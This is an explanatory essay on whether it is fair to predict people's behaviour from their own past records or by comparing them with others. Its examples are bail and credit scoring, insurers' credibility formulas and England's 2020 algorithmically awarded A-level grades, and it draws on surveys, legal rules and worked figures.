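Choice seems to matter surprisingly little, but the wording of the question may partly explain this. Respondents rated whether a person *can change* the information by making a choice, not whether the person was responsible for it. Nobody can now undo a parole violation from 2012, even if it was a free choice at the time. Someone who believes that people should answer for their past choices could therefore disagree that defendants can change their criminal history and still consider it fair to use.

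The statement about causation has a similar difficulty. When an old burglary predicts a new one, this is usually because both have the same cause, such as a drug habit or a willingness to steal, and not because the first caused the second. Respondents may have ignored this distinction or applied it in different ways, and they disagreed a good deal about the causal statements for each of the ten inputs.

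### Other surveys on courts and credit

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked Americans with at least a bachelor's degree which facts a program should use to predict reoffending. Support for using criminal history was equally strong, with 91.5 percent considering it acceptable, compared with 35.5 percent for age, 17.5 percent for sex and 6 percent for race.

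In the main part of that experiment, 234 participants looked at pairs of real defendants from Maryland with very similar records but different predicted risks. In one pair, both defendants had 15 previous arrests, but the one with a single conviction was rated low risk and the one with two convictions high risk. Participants who saw only the charges and criminal histories called such differences fair 54 percent of the time. So although almost all people accept criminal history as an input, they are divided about how much a small difference in it should count.

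One participant who saw the defendants' ages pointed out that an older defendant's conviction might be from more than 20 years ago. Others thought it fair to rate a younger defendant as riskier, because young people are less mature and have more years left to commit crimes.

In *Evidence-based sentencing*, Scurich and Monahan (2016) asked over 600 people, weighted to represent the US population, whether they would support shorter sentences for older offenders than for younger ones, for women than for men, and for white offenders than for black ones, all else equal. More than three-quarters were open to using age and almost half to using gender, while more than three-quarters opposed using race. The abstract doesn't mention a question about past conduct, so the study isn't evidence that people support using a person's own record.

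The finding on age counts against the idea that people accept only factors a person has chosen, since nobody chooses their age. People may find age less objectionable than race because everyone who lives long enough gets the benefit of being old. The figure in the 2025 study may be lower because of the question's wording, since agreeing that a program should use age is a stronger commitment than being open to it.

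Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss later surveyed 420 Californians about algorithms for bail. According to Palo Alto University's *Bail reform*, respondents were open to using most risk factors but thought age was less important than others. On average, they would release a defendant whose risk of absconding or reoffending was 33 percent or less and detain one whose risk was 60 percent or more, though answers varied widely. If the estimates are accurate, 40 of every 100 people detained at exactly 60 percent would not have absconded or reoffended. People who approve of judging defendants on their own records still have to decide how many such mistakes to accept.

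In 2018, Pew Research Center asked Americans about four automated systems, including a finance score and a parole score. The finance score helps businesses decide whom to offer loans and other services. It draws on many kinds of behaviour and personal characteristics, not just financial ones. The parole score compares a prisoner's data with data on other people convicted of crimes. *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* reports that 32 percent called the finance score fair to consumers, while about half called the parole score fair to prisoners.

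If people objected mainly to being compared with others, we would expect them to rate the parole score worse than the finance score, because the parole score's description explicitly mentioned the comparison. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this only hints that comparison isn't the main objection. The finance score's low rating does show that people don't accept every use of a person's own behaviour. Of the 68 percent who thought the score unacceptable, 26 percent complained about privacy, and 9 percent said that online habits had nothing to do with creditworthiness. People can think behaviour an unfair basis for a loan and still prefer it to demographics. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, describes a 2017 survey in which people thought discriminatory job advertising worse when it relied on demographics than when it relied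 on online behaviour.

Pew Research Center also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Of the 56 percent who found the parole score unacceptable, 26 percent (roughly one in seven Americans overall) said that every person or situation is different and that a program would have difficulty capturing this. One woman said the program seemed to determine a person's future from "another person's choices". MP said something very similar in the British interviews.

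Almost as many, 25 percent, said the score left no room for personal growth or might rely on poor information. "People can change", another woman wrote. This objection applies equally to a prediction based only on the prisoner's own record. People raised these objections unprompted, so more might agree with either one if asked directly.

### Performance reviews

None of the lending or bail surveys described so far asked people to choose between being judged on their own past and being compared with others. *How temporal and social comparisons in performance evaluation affect fairness perceptions* (Chun, Brockner and De Cremer, 2018) came closer, in the workplace. Its four studies compared reviews that measure employees against their own past performance with reviews that measure them against their colleagues. *People Don't Want to Be Compared with Others in Performance Reviews*, by the same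 researchers, puts the total number of participants at 1,024, all American or Dutch employees.

Participants thought comparison with their own past was fairer, both as a procedure and as a way of treating a person. The researchers' analysis suggests this was because they felt the evaluator was treating them as individuals. CBIA's *Study* (2018), a Connecticut business group's summary of the research, adds that comparison with colleagues can make employees feel like "one of the masses" and make them less receptive to feedback, good or bad.

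This is the most direct evidence that people prefer to be judged against their own record, but a performance review uses that record differently than a bank does. If a saleswoman sold 40 cars last year and 50 this year, her manager uses last year's figure as a benchmark and congratulates her on improving. A lender uses her past payments as evidence of whether she will repay, not as a standard for her to improve on. The benchmark can also work against good employees. A reader commenting on the CBIA article complained that managers use the principle as an excuse to expect more of some people than of their peers.

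Comparing people with their own past also helps little when they are competing for the same thing. If three candidates for one promotion have each improved by 10%, the employer still has to compare them with one another. CBIA accepts that managers may prefer to compare colleagues when they set pay, bonuses and promotions. These decisions resemble a bank's decisions more than performance conversations do.

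The preference for comparison with one's own past also varies between cultures. Chun (2018), in *Social comparison in performance appraisal*, found that employees in collectivistic cultures, which emphasise a person's place in a group, thought comparison with colleagues fairer than employees in individualistic cultures did. Chun attributes this to local norms, since people in collectivistic cultures tend to see such comparison as a necessary part of a review. The preference may therefore be weaker outside countries like the United States and the Netherlands.

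### The argument for using past conduct

Someone who thinks it fair to predict from a person's own record could defend this view as follows:

1. **Choice:** the person chose to act as she did.
2. **Foresight:** she could have foreseen that the act might later count against her.
3. **Disposition:** the act shows a lasting tendency to behave in that way.
4. **Conclusion:** a decider may therefore hold the act against her when predicting what she will do.

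The conclusion depends on a further principle, that people may fairly be disadvantaged by a sound prediction if they had a real chance to avoid it. Choice and foresight bear on whether a person had that chance, and disposition bears on whether the prediction is sound. An insurer who cares only about accuracy could ignore choice and foresight and just as well use age. Prediction is unnecessary for a judge who considers only what an offender deserves.

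People can easily confuse how likely an offender is to reoffend with how much they are to blame. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Behavioral Science Evidence*, the law professor John Monahan and a colleague found that risk assessment in sentencing suffers from this confusion. Youth, for example, makes an offender less blameworthy but more likely to reoffend, so it is a reason for both leniency and caution.

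Four invented cases show where the argument is weak. Leon is 31 and stole a car when he was 15. Ruth stopped paying a credit card debt 15 years ago and has paid every bill since. Daniel used heroin for six years and stopped four years ago. Carol served a three-year prison sentence for fraud.

#### Was the conduct a choice?

Many people think that choices deserve special weight. In *Algorithms that predict crime are watching*, Dancy argues that authorities should base decisions and penalties on behaviour alone, not on a person's physical, mental or social characteristics. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson connects attention to people's choices with respect for their autonomy. Carol's fraud fits this view well because she planned it as an adult.

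Leon's theft fits less well, because a boy of 15 has not chosen his family or neighbourhood and may have had little choice of friends. If two older friends talked him into stealing the car, his record partly reflects their influence. Most respondents in the bail survey thought it unfair to use friends' crimes directly, but a program can pick up some of the same information from Leon's own file without anyone objecting.

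Addiction probably weakened Daniel's control over his drug use, but he kept some control, since he managed to stop. A lender who treats his six years of heroin use as a choice must, to be consistent, also treat his four years without it as a choice rather than luck.

A defender of the argument can reply that choice comes in degrees and that a decider should give less weight to conduct that was less free. This is reasonable, but most records lack the information it requires. Ruth's credit file would show that she stopped paying, but not whether she had lost her job or spent the money on a holiday.

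Some entries, such as arrests, record a police officer's action rather than a choice by the person. If two teenagers smoke cannabis on different streets and the police patrol only one of the streets, only one teenager gets a record. The two Maryland defendants with 15 arrests each had only one and two convictions respectively, so no court had established most of the conduct that participants saw as their "history".

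#### Could the person foresee that it would count?

Jorgensen argues in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that the police and the courts can use statistical prediction without violating the right to be treated as an individual. For this, she argues, citizens must be able to anticipate which facts will serve as predictors and act intentionally to avoid them.

Carol meets this condition easily, because everyone knows that courts and employers take fraud seriously. Ruth presumably knew that an unpaid card debt would make it harder to borrow, but she might not have guessed that an insurer would use it to price her car insurance. Leon, at 15, could foresee that the police might catch him, but he could hardly have foreseen that an employer's software would read the conviction 16 years later.

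The condition could require a person to foresee the particular use of their record, or only to know that the act was wrong. If knowing the act was wrong is enough, anyone who commits a crime can expect almost any later consequence, so the condition does little to protect them. It would also fail to cover debts, which are not usually wrong to take on. If the person must foresee the particular use, a company that finds a new use for old data should apply it only to behaviour after it announces that use. Few scoring systems could meet that standard. The finance score in the Pew survey would fall far short, because people could not have known that years of ordinary online activity would affect whether they could get a loan.

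Foresight also matters for a practical reason. If lenders announce that missed payments will count, borrowers have a reason to pay on time, but an announcement today can't influence what Ruth did 15 years ago.

#### Does it show a lasting disposition?

Ruth's default is weak evidence of how she handles money now. Her record also includes 15 years of paid bills, and someone who believes in judging her on her own record should want the lender to count those too. A person can object to selective use of her record and still accept the principle of judging her on it.

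Leon's offence is also a weaker guide to his behaviour at 31 than it was at 16. People tend to reoffend less as they get older, and he hasn't stolen another car in the 15 years since. We can be less confident that Daniel's past heroin use has become less predictive. Four years without heroin is a considerable achievement, but people do relapse, and his risk may well be higher than that of someone who never used the drug.

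A prediction can be reasonable and still hurt. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, discuss someone who has been fighting a drinking problem successfully for several months. A colleague spills wine on his sleeve at a reception, and when he gets home his partner smells it and believes he is drinking again. He is naturally offended by the belief itself, even if his partner does nothing about it. Some philosophers think such a belief can wrong a person, but Enoch and Spectre deny it.

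If they are right, Daniel can complain about what a lender does with its estimate that he might relapse, but not about the estimate itself. The lender could reply that it will trust him once he has stayed clean for long enough, but until then he is disadvantaged by other people's uncertainty, however firm his recovery is. Better data on relapse could not alone settle how long that period should be, because the answer also depends on how the risk should be shared.

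Lenders may learn less about people than they suppose, even from financial records. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares a widely used score with a machine learning model that predicts default substantially better. By the model's estimates, the conventional score puts 41 percent of consumers in the wrong risk category, and the errors are worse for people with low scores, whom lenders are most likely to turn down. These findings support using financial records more skilfully rather than ignoring them.

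#### What if the person has already paid for it?

Carol can accept that she chose to commit fraud, knew the risks and might even do it again, and still object to losing a job or a loan as well, because three years in prison was her punishment.

The usual reply is that a bank which refuses her is protecting itself, not punishing her. This is fairly convincing if she wants to manage the bank's accounts. It is less convincing if she wants to rent a flat, since the fraud is weak evidence of whether she would be a good tenant. It is also less convincing if every bank and employer takes the same precaution, because together they can exclude her from ordinary life more thoroughly than a judge did.

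The reply is weakest when the consequence is more time in prison. The Sentencing Project's *Re-Punished for the Past* reports that American courts often add years or decades to a sentence because of earlier convictions, with little evidence that this makes the public safer. The Sentencing Project campaigns for shorter sentences, so it is likely to stress the harms of long ones. But if the extra years don't make the public safer, they can't be justified as a precaution, and supporters have to explain why the earlier offence makes the later one deserve more punishment.

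Risk scores can make the problem worse. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* points out that criminal history was central to sentencing before courts adopted statistical tools, and that the tools also give it considerable weight. If Carol commits another offence, a judge might lengthen her sentence because of the fraud, then lengthen it again because of a risk score that is high largely due to the same fraud.

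Each of the four people has a different complaint, so no single correction would satisfy them all. Leon and Ruth need decision-makers to discount old conduct, Daniel needs them to credit recent conduct, and Carol needs them to limit what they use the record for. The argument works best when the conduct is recent, freely chosen and directly relevant to the decision, and the decision has modest consequences. An example is a bank refusing a loan to someone who defaulted on another loan last year despite having the money to repay it.

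### Legal limits on old records

Legislators have mostly dealt with old conduct by setting time limits. In Britain, the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 makes many convictions "spent" after a set period, and the person may then usually answer "no" when an employer or insurer asks about a criminal record. In England and Wales, since October 2023, a prison sentence of up to one year becomes spent one year after it ends. The period is four years for sentences between one and four years, and seven for longer ones, except for certain serious violent, sexual and terrorist offences. For people who were under 18 when convicted, these periods are halved.

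If Leon served six months in custody for the car, his conviction became spent when he was still a teenager. Carol must wait four years from the end of her sentence for hers to become spent. Neither can rely on a conviction being spent when applying for certain jobs, such as work with children, and criminal courts may still look at spent convictions. Under the Sentencing Act 2020, English judges must consider how relevant an earlier conviction is to the new offence, and how long ago it was, before they treat it as a reason for a heavier sentence. Respondents in the surveys raised both points, among other considerations.

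In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally stops credit bureaus from reporting unpaid debts after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. Ruth's old card debt should not appear when she applies for another card, but the Act lifts these limits for loans of $150,000 or more, so the debt could still be reported if she applied for an ordinary mortgage. The Act also sets no time limit on reporting criminal convictions. British credit reference agencies keep defaults on file for six years.

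In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA could not keep records of people's discharge from their remaining debts after bankruptcy for longer than the public insolvency register did. SCHUFA kept these records for three years, although the register deleted them after six months. The Court reasoned that a discharge is meant to let the person take part in economic life again, which applies whether or not the records are still useful for prediction.

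A fixed time limit is a crude guide to risk, because a debt can count in full one week and not at all the next, although the borrower has not changed. A model could instead reduce the weight of a debt gradually as it gets older. But Ruth would then be at a disadvantage for as long as the debt had any predictive value, whereas deletion gives her a date after which she can stop worrying about it.

Time limits also don't protect people who have to report their own past. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they used heroin, cocaine, crack or meth as juveniles, so a man of 50 who answers honestly may give the program information that is in no official file. Daniel would face the same difficulty with any lender or insurer who was allowed to ask about his past.

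Removing records can also lead decision-makers back to comparing applicants with other people. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws there banned questions about criminal records on application forms. Among employers who had previously asked about records, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change and 43 percent more after it. Apparently, some employers who could no longer see an applicant's record had begun to guess it from his race.

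## How a prediction combines a person's record with other people's

Most people would think it worse to guess an applicant's record from his race than to read the record itself. But it is hard to say how the two methods differ, because any prediction from a record also relies on what other people did.

### One refusal, two true descriptions

Suppose Nadia's bank has these records on its 10,000 past borrowers. The figures are invented, and for simplicity, no borrower missed more than two payments in the year before applying.

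| Payments missed in the previous year | Borrowers | Later defaulted | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,400 | 420 | 5% |
| One | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Two | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| All borrowers | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |

The bank could tell Nadia that it refused her because she missed two payments. Or it could say it refused her because 120 of the 800 people who missed two payments went on to default, three times the rate among people who missed none. Both explanations are true and describe the same calculation, but the first sounds like a judgement of her own record and the second like a comparison with strangers. The style of an explanation can therefore hide or reveal the comparison.

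The prediction for Nadia could change even if her own record stayed the same, because it also depends on what other borrowers did. If only 40 of the 800 had defaulted, their rate would be 5 percent, the same as for people who missed no payments. Her missed payments would then predict nothing, and the bank would have no reason to hold them against her. If only 16 had defaulted, the missed payments would count in her favour. The bank can rule out this implausible result only by looking at what borrowers actually did.

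Changing Nadia's record while leaving the other borrowers' records alone also changes the prediction. The 15 percent can't be divided into a part that comes from her and a part that comes from the 800, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part that comes from its width and a part that comes from its height.

Nadia's record alone is not enough for the bank to predict whether she will default. She missed two of her last twelve monthly payments, or 17 percent, but she has never defaulted, so her history does not show how often late payment leads to default. Even a forecast of next month's payment assumes that people's payment habits persist, which the bank knows mainly from observing many people.

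Debts count against an applicant because other people with similar debts failed to repay. So when the interviewee AS approved of refusing a loan to a man with large debts, AS was approving of a comparison with others.

### Does all evidence rest on generalisation?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended a general version of this argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that all evidence about an individual rests on generalisations, including evidence that courts treat as direct.

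He discusses a standard puzzle in legal theory. A bus forces a driver off the road at night, and the only evidence about who owned it is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses in town. Most people think a court should not make the company pay on that evidence alone. They would be happier with an eyewitness who says the bus was blue, even if witnesses in such conditions are right only 80 percent of the time. But a jury believes the witness because of a generalisation about other witnesses, that people with normal eyesight usually get colours right.

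Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, reaches a similar conclusion about computer profiling. Hinsch denies any "categorical gap" between statistics about groups and knowledge of an individual. What we believe about one person always depends partly on what we know about others who share some feature with that person. The demand "Don't judge me by my group" therefore leads to "Don't judge me by my past", and Hinsch thinks neither can be a strict rule of fairness. Someone who refused to judge people by their past could not trust a friend because the friend had kept promises, or expect fair rulings from a judge who had always given them.

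This is a strong reply to MP's objection in the interviews. Nadia is a different person from the 800 borrowers who missed two payments, but if that alone made the comparison unfair, it would also be unfair for the bank to use her own missed payments.

The argument does not show that all generalisations are equally good evidence or equally fair. Hinsch accepts that it is unfair to act on a sound profile when the decision-maker knows, or could easily find out, that it gives the wrong result for a particular person.

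The witness's testimony also differs from the bus company's market share in a way that Schauer's argument doesn't rule out. If a red bus had forced the driver off the road, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 80 percent of the buses. Similarly, if Nadia were more careful with money, her file would probably show fewer missed payments, but the default rate in her street would be almost the same. Her record depends on what she is like. The bank needs other people's results to know how closely it does, but her record is still a different sort of evidence from her address.

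This may be what many people have in mind when they prefer a prediction from someone's own record. But the difference is one of degree, because records like Ruth's go out of date, and an address may be some evidence of how careful someone is if careful people tend to choose certain streets.

### Choosing the group

The bank needs other people's results, so it must decide whose to use. Nadia belongs to many groups, and their default rates differ. The first two rows below come from the earlier table, and all the figures are invented.

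| Past borrowers who resemble Nadia | Defaulted | Rate | Decision at a 10% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 600 of 10,000 | 6% | Lend |
| Missed two payments last year | 120 of 800 | 15% | Refuse |
| Also missed none in the five years before | 12 of 150 | 8% | Lend |
| Also rent their homes | 6 of 40 | 15% | Refuse |
| Also work in the same trade | 0 of 3 | 0% | Lend |

Every row is accurate and Nadia fits every description, so she has no single probability of default in the way that she has a single height. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A *reference class* is the group whose outcomes someone uses to estimate one person's probability, and its *base rate* is the share of the group that has the outcome. The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out that any individual belongs to countless such groups.

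Hinsch gives a similar example. People in a certain neighbourhood often default on bank loans, which seems to justify a bad credit rating for anyone who lives there. But self-employed women there may default much less often. Hinsch advises using all the relevant evidence and choosing the most specific group that makes a statistical difference.

That advice rules out the first row of the table, which ignores Nadia's missed payments. It helps less further down, where the groups are more specific but smaller. With 12 defaults among 150 people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 4 to 13 percent, a range that includes the bank's cutoff. With 6 among 40, it could be from about 7 to 29 percent. A group of three gives the bank almost no information about the true rate. If the bank keeps adding details, it eventually reaches a group that contains only Nadia, and she hasn't repaid or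 defaulted yet.

A statistical model eases this difficulty by pooling information. It might use data from all 10,000 borrowers to estimate the effect of renting, assuming that the effect is the same for people with and without missed payments. But engineers still have to choose which details to include and which assumptions to make.

MP's objection makes more sense as a complaint about the reference class. Evidence can support the claim "You compared me with the wrong people." For example, Nadia could point to her five clean years, and the bank could check whether borrowers with that history do better.

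### The insurers' formula

Nadia's own payments also form a group, the most specific one available. But that group is small, and other people's payments, though less like hers, are far more numerous. Insurers have long had to weigh these two kinds of evidence when they set a premium for a customer who has made only a few claims.

In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), the mathematician Hans Bühlmann defined experience rating as a system in which a customer's premium depends on that same customer's claims. The textbook chapter Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* sets out the usual formula:

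estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate

Z = n / (n + K)

Here n is the number of observations of the customer. Z, the *credibility*, is the weight given to the customer's own record, and the group rate gets the rest. K is a constant that determines how quickly Z increases with n.

The formula works for missed payments as well as insurance claims. Suppose people in a borrower's group miss 10 percent of their payments and K is 20.

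| Own record | Z | Own rate | Estimated chance of missing a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0 | None yet | 10% |
| 3 missed in 10 | 1/3 | 30% | 16.7% |
| None missed in 40 | 2/3 | 0% | 3.3% |

For the second borrower, a third of 30 percent plus two-thirds of 10 percent makes 16.7 percent. Another way to get the same answer is to imagine that every borrower starts with 20 earlier payments and missed two of them, the group's average rate. Adding the second borrower's real payments makes 5 missed out of 30. For the third borrower, the total is 2 missed out of 60. The longer a borrower's real record, the less the imaginary payments affect the prediction.

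After 180 monthly payments, or fifteen years, the borrower's own record has 90 percent of the weight, and its share never reaches 100 percent. An older method does allow a record to have all the weight, which is called full credibility. If an insurer wants the observed number of claims to fall within 5 percent of the expected number at least 90 percent of the time, full credibility requires about 1,082 claims, which a large fleet of lorries might reach but an ordinary driver will not.

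#### What still comes from other people

The group rate and K both come from other people's records. An insurer calculates K by dividing the average chance variation in one customer's results by the real variation between customers. K is large when customers are nearly alike, because an unusual record is then probably luck, and small when they differ a lot.

The effect can be large. In each row below, the borrower has missed 3 payments in 10 and the group rate is 10 percent. The rows differ only in how much the other borrowers vary from one another.

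| Typical distance of a borrower's true rate from 10% | K | Estimate for this borrower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 99 | 11.8% |
| 6.5 percentage points | 20 | 16.7% |
| 10 percentage points | 8 | 21.1% |

Insurers estimate K from data on many customers, though according to Open Actuarial Textbooks they sometimes choose it by judgement. A smaller K makes premiums respond more quickly to a customer's claims, and so makes them less stable.

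A careful borrower can also get a higher estimate because of the group. Suppose two people have each made 40 payments and missed none, but one belongs to a group that misses 10 percent of payments and the other to a group that misses 30 percent. With K at 20 for both, their estimates are 3.3 percent and 10 percent, although their records are identical. The second borrower has good reason to complain about being judged by other people's missed payments. That complaint weakens as the record grows, because after 400 perfect payments each, the estimates would be 0.5 and 1.4 percent.

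Other people's records have the most influence on predictions for people with no record of their own, such as an 18-year-old or someone who has just moved to the country. The formula assigns them the group's rate. They may want a lender to judge them on their own conduct, but the lender has no information about it.

Using group data can also protect people. A borrower who misses her first-ever payment has missed 100 percent of her payments so far. A lender using only her record would have to predict that she will miss every future payment. Combining her record with a group rate of 10 percent, with K at 20, lowers the estimate to 14.3 percent.

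In its standard form, the formula assumes that a customer's risk stays the same over time, so it counts a payment missed fifteen years ago as much as one missed last month. An ordinary credit score is also more complicated, since it uses many details and has no single Z. But the formula shows what a preference for someone's own record can sensibly mean. A lender can use other people's results to estimate how much Nadia's missed payments matter and to fill in for what it does not know about her. It always needs the first use, but it needs the second less as it learns more about her.

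### England's grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. In England these included A-levels, the exams that most university applicants take at 18. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award grades.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved and ranked their pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. The grades were generous. If Ofqual had accepted them, the share of A-level entries with an A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

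Ofqual therefore used teachers' rankings of pupils, but used teachers' grades only in small classes. A statistical model set how many of each grade a school would get in a subject, and the ranking determined which pupils got them.

#### From a school's past to a pupil's grade

The model started with the school's A-level results in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse than earlier pupils in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16:

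this year's share = past share + r × (prediction for this year's pupils − prediction for past pupils)

Both predictions came from a national table showing how pupils with different GCSE results had later done at A-level. The factor r reduced the adjustment when some pupils' GCSE results were missing.

In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7 percent of a school's past pupils had achieved at least a B. Based on GCSE results alone, the national table predicted that 43.7 percent of this year's pupils would do so, compared with 38.3 percent of the earlier pupils, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With r at 0.89, the school's predicted share for this year was 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5 percent. The class had 35 pupils, so those ranked 1 to 17 would get at least a B. The pupil ranked 35th would get a U, meaning ungraded, mainly because 4 of the school's 89 earlier pupils had received one.

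The last step moved the grade boundaries nationwide so that each subject's results matched a national prediction. The grades of pupils near a boundary could still go up or down.

In a smaller, invented example, Amina's school had 60 pupils in her subject over the past three years. Six got an A, 18 a B, 24 a C and 12 a D, and nobody got an A*. This year there are 20 pupils, whose GCSE results are similar to those of the earlier pupils, so the school gets two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. Amina's teacher ranked her first and gave her an A*, but she gets an A. If the teacher gave As to the next five pupils in the ranking, four of them drop to a B.

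Suppose Amina also had outstanding GCSE results. In Ofqual's sample national table, 36.1 percent of pupils in the top tenth at GCSE got an A*, compared with 0.5 percent of those in the fifth tenth. If Amina replaces a pupil from the fifth tenth, the predicted share of A*s in her class of 20 rises by 1.8 percentage points. That is about a third of one A*, which rounds down to none. Her own record improves the forecast for the class, but not by enough to change her grade, unless the national adjustment helps her.

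Ofqual acknowledged in its technical report that a pupil's own earlier results did not dictate the outcome, because the model used them only to predict results for groups. Amina's case is also an example of the reference class problem, in which a prediction depends on the group chosen for comparison. More than a third of pupils with GCSE results like hers get an A*, but none of the last 60 pupils at her school did. The method gave priority to the school's past results.

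UnHerd (2020) called the process "closer to buying car insurance than taking an exam", because other pupils' past results influenced a grade more than the pupil's own achievements did. The comparison is slightly inexact, because a driver with a long, clean record can gradually get a lower rate than the group's, whereas nothing Amina had done could give her own results more weight than those of earlier pupils.

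Amina's rank was the only information that distinguished her from her classmates, and it was itself a comparison with them. A commentary published by HEPI, a higher education think tank, pointed out that the method replaced a national competition with one between classmates for a limited number of good grades. If Amina's best friend had moved up a place, someone else would have had to move down.

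#### The case for the method

Ofqual had a serious reason for relying on schools' past results. Some teachers had graded more generously than others, and there had been no time to train them all to a common standard. If Ofqual had accepted the teachers' grades, pupils with cautious teachers would have lost university places to equally able pupils with optimistic ones. This is also a complaint about fairness between individuals, although the pupils who lost places could not have known that this was why.

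Ofqual also tested the model on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90 percent of grades to within one grade. Ofqual assumed in this test that teachers would rank their pupils correctly, which nobody could check for 2020. The measure also counts a prediction that is one grade out as a success, though a pupil can lose a university place over one grade.

A model can do well on this test and still be predictably wrong about particular pupils. Unusually strong pupils at schools with weak results were obviously at risk. The regulator, Ofqual, said in *Fairness in awarding* (2020), published a week before results day, that a school could appeal if its past results were an unreliable guide, and mentioned able pupils whose expected grades were out of line with the school's history. Pupils could ask their school to check its submission for errors.

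#### Small classes

Statistics about a handful of pupils are unreliable, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured class size as the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of the number of pupils entered this year and the total entered over the earlier years. Ofqual used teachers' grades if the result was below 5 and only the statistical model if it was above 15. In between, it blended the two, giving teachers' grades steadily less weight as the number rose.

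Amina's class of 20, with 60 earlier pupils, had an average size of 30, so her teacher's grade did not count. In a class of 6 with 18 earlier pupils, the average would have been 9, and teachers' grades would have had 60 percent of the weight. In a class of 2 with 6 earlier pupils, the average would have been 3, and Amina would have received her A*.

Ofqual had considered a smoother blend:

(n × school's prediction + 6 × teachers' grades) / (n + 6)

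This has the same form as the insurers' formula, with K equal to 6. In insurance, n counts observations of the customer, so a larger n reduces the influence of the group. Here n is the average class size, so a larger n gives more weight to the school's history and less to teachers' knowledge of this year's pupils. Under the blend, teachers' grades would have kept a sixth of the weight in a class like Amina's. Ofqual rejected the blend partly because it wanted statistics alone to determine the results of larger classes.

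The rule affected some subjects more than others. Statistics alone determined the grades in 71 percent of the schools that taught mathematics, but in only 2 percent of those that taught German. The share of pupils with at least an A was 0.4 percentage points above the national prediction in mathematics and 15.8 points above it in German. Two pupils whose teachers thought equally well of them could get different grades because one had chosen a more popular subject.

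### Protests and withdrawal

Pupils received their grades on 13 August 2020. Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1 percent were lower than the teacher's grade, 58.7 percent were the same and 2.2 percent were higher. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5 percent of all grades fell by two or more.

Scotland's exams authority had already lowered about a quarter of the grades that teachers recommended, and pupils there had protested with the slogan "I am not my postcode", as ZDNet's *When algorithms define kids by postcode* (2020) reported. Pupils in England now protested too. On 17 August the government dropped the calculated grades and let teachers' grades stand, according to *The algorithm will screw you* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023).

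The English model did not use postcodes, but schools draw most of their pupils from nearby, so the slogan was roughly right. It is less clear whether the model hurt poorer pupils more. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found that the grades teachers submitted (centre assessment grades, or CAGs) were adjusted by similar amounts across groups. Better-off pupils lost more at A* and A, and poorer pupils lost more at lower grades. These averages cannot show what happened to a pupil like Amina, who was in difficulty because she differed from others at her school.

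Kikerpill, Siibak and Männiste, in *When Postal Codes Matter More Than Studying*, say that the algorithm lowered nearly 36 percent of the grades of students from more marginalised groups. This appears to be a mistake, since 35.6 percent is the share of all A-level grades that fell by exactly one grade.

### What people objected to

Kikerpill and colleagues studied how people talked about fairness in 329 news articles from 122 outlets. They sorted the comments by four meanings of "fair": applying a rule correctly, meeting legitimate expectations, treating like cases alike, and giving people what they deserve for their actions.

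One letter-writer said that a school's past results had "no bearing" on how an individual pupil performed this year. This is wrong as a claim about prediction, because the model could not have done so well on the 2019 results if schools' histories were irrelevant. It is much more plausible as a claim about what a pupil deserves, since Amina did not do the earlier pupils' work, however well it predicted her grade.

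Another pupil, at a London comprehensive with excellent teachers and strong past results, said his peers deserved better than a "postcode lottery". He objected even though he expected the system to work well for him, so disappointment with one's own grade cannot explain every complaint.

Another pupil wanted to sit the exams planned for 2021 to show the grade "I truly deserve", rather than get one from an algorithm or even a teacher. This objection applies to any prediction, including one by somebody who knows the pupil well.

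News articles can show which arguments people used, but not how common each one was. Journalists choose whom to quote, and *The Guardian* alone published 76 of the 329 articles.

Bhopal and Myers interviewed 53 A-level students whose exams had been cancelled, most of whom hoped to start university that autumn, and also surveyed 583 students. Heaton and colleagues report that only 21 percent of those surveyed were happy with their results, and that students from every type of school felt the algorithm gave little or no value to their individual experience. This supports the idea that pupils minded the neglect of their own record, but they also minded losing grades. When the government restored teachers' grades, about two-fifths of A-level grades went up, so pupils' relief at the decision does not show which method they thought fairer.

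Heaton and colleagues analysed 18,239 tweets to see whom people blamed. They found that people blamed the algorithm, the government and Ofqual, but rarely students. The analysis does not show whether people disliked comparison with other pupils.

Part of the anger may have come from a disagreement about what grades are for. In *Attitudes to fair assessment in the light of COVID-19* (2021), Shaw and Nisbet argue that assessment professionals think about fairness almost entirely as treating comparable people alike, and neglect what people deserve and can legitimately expect. Ofqual's method fits that description because it was meant to make a B from one school worth the same as a B from another, while many pupils wanted a grade they had earned.

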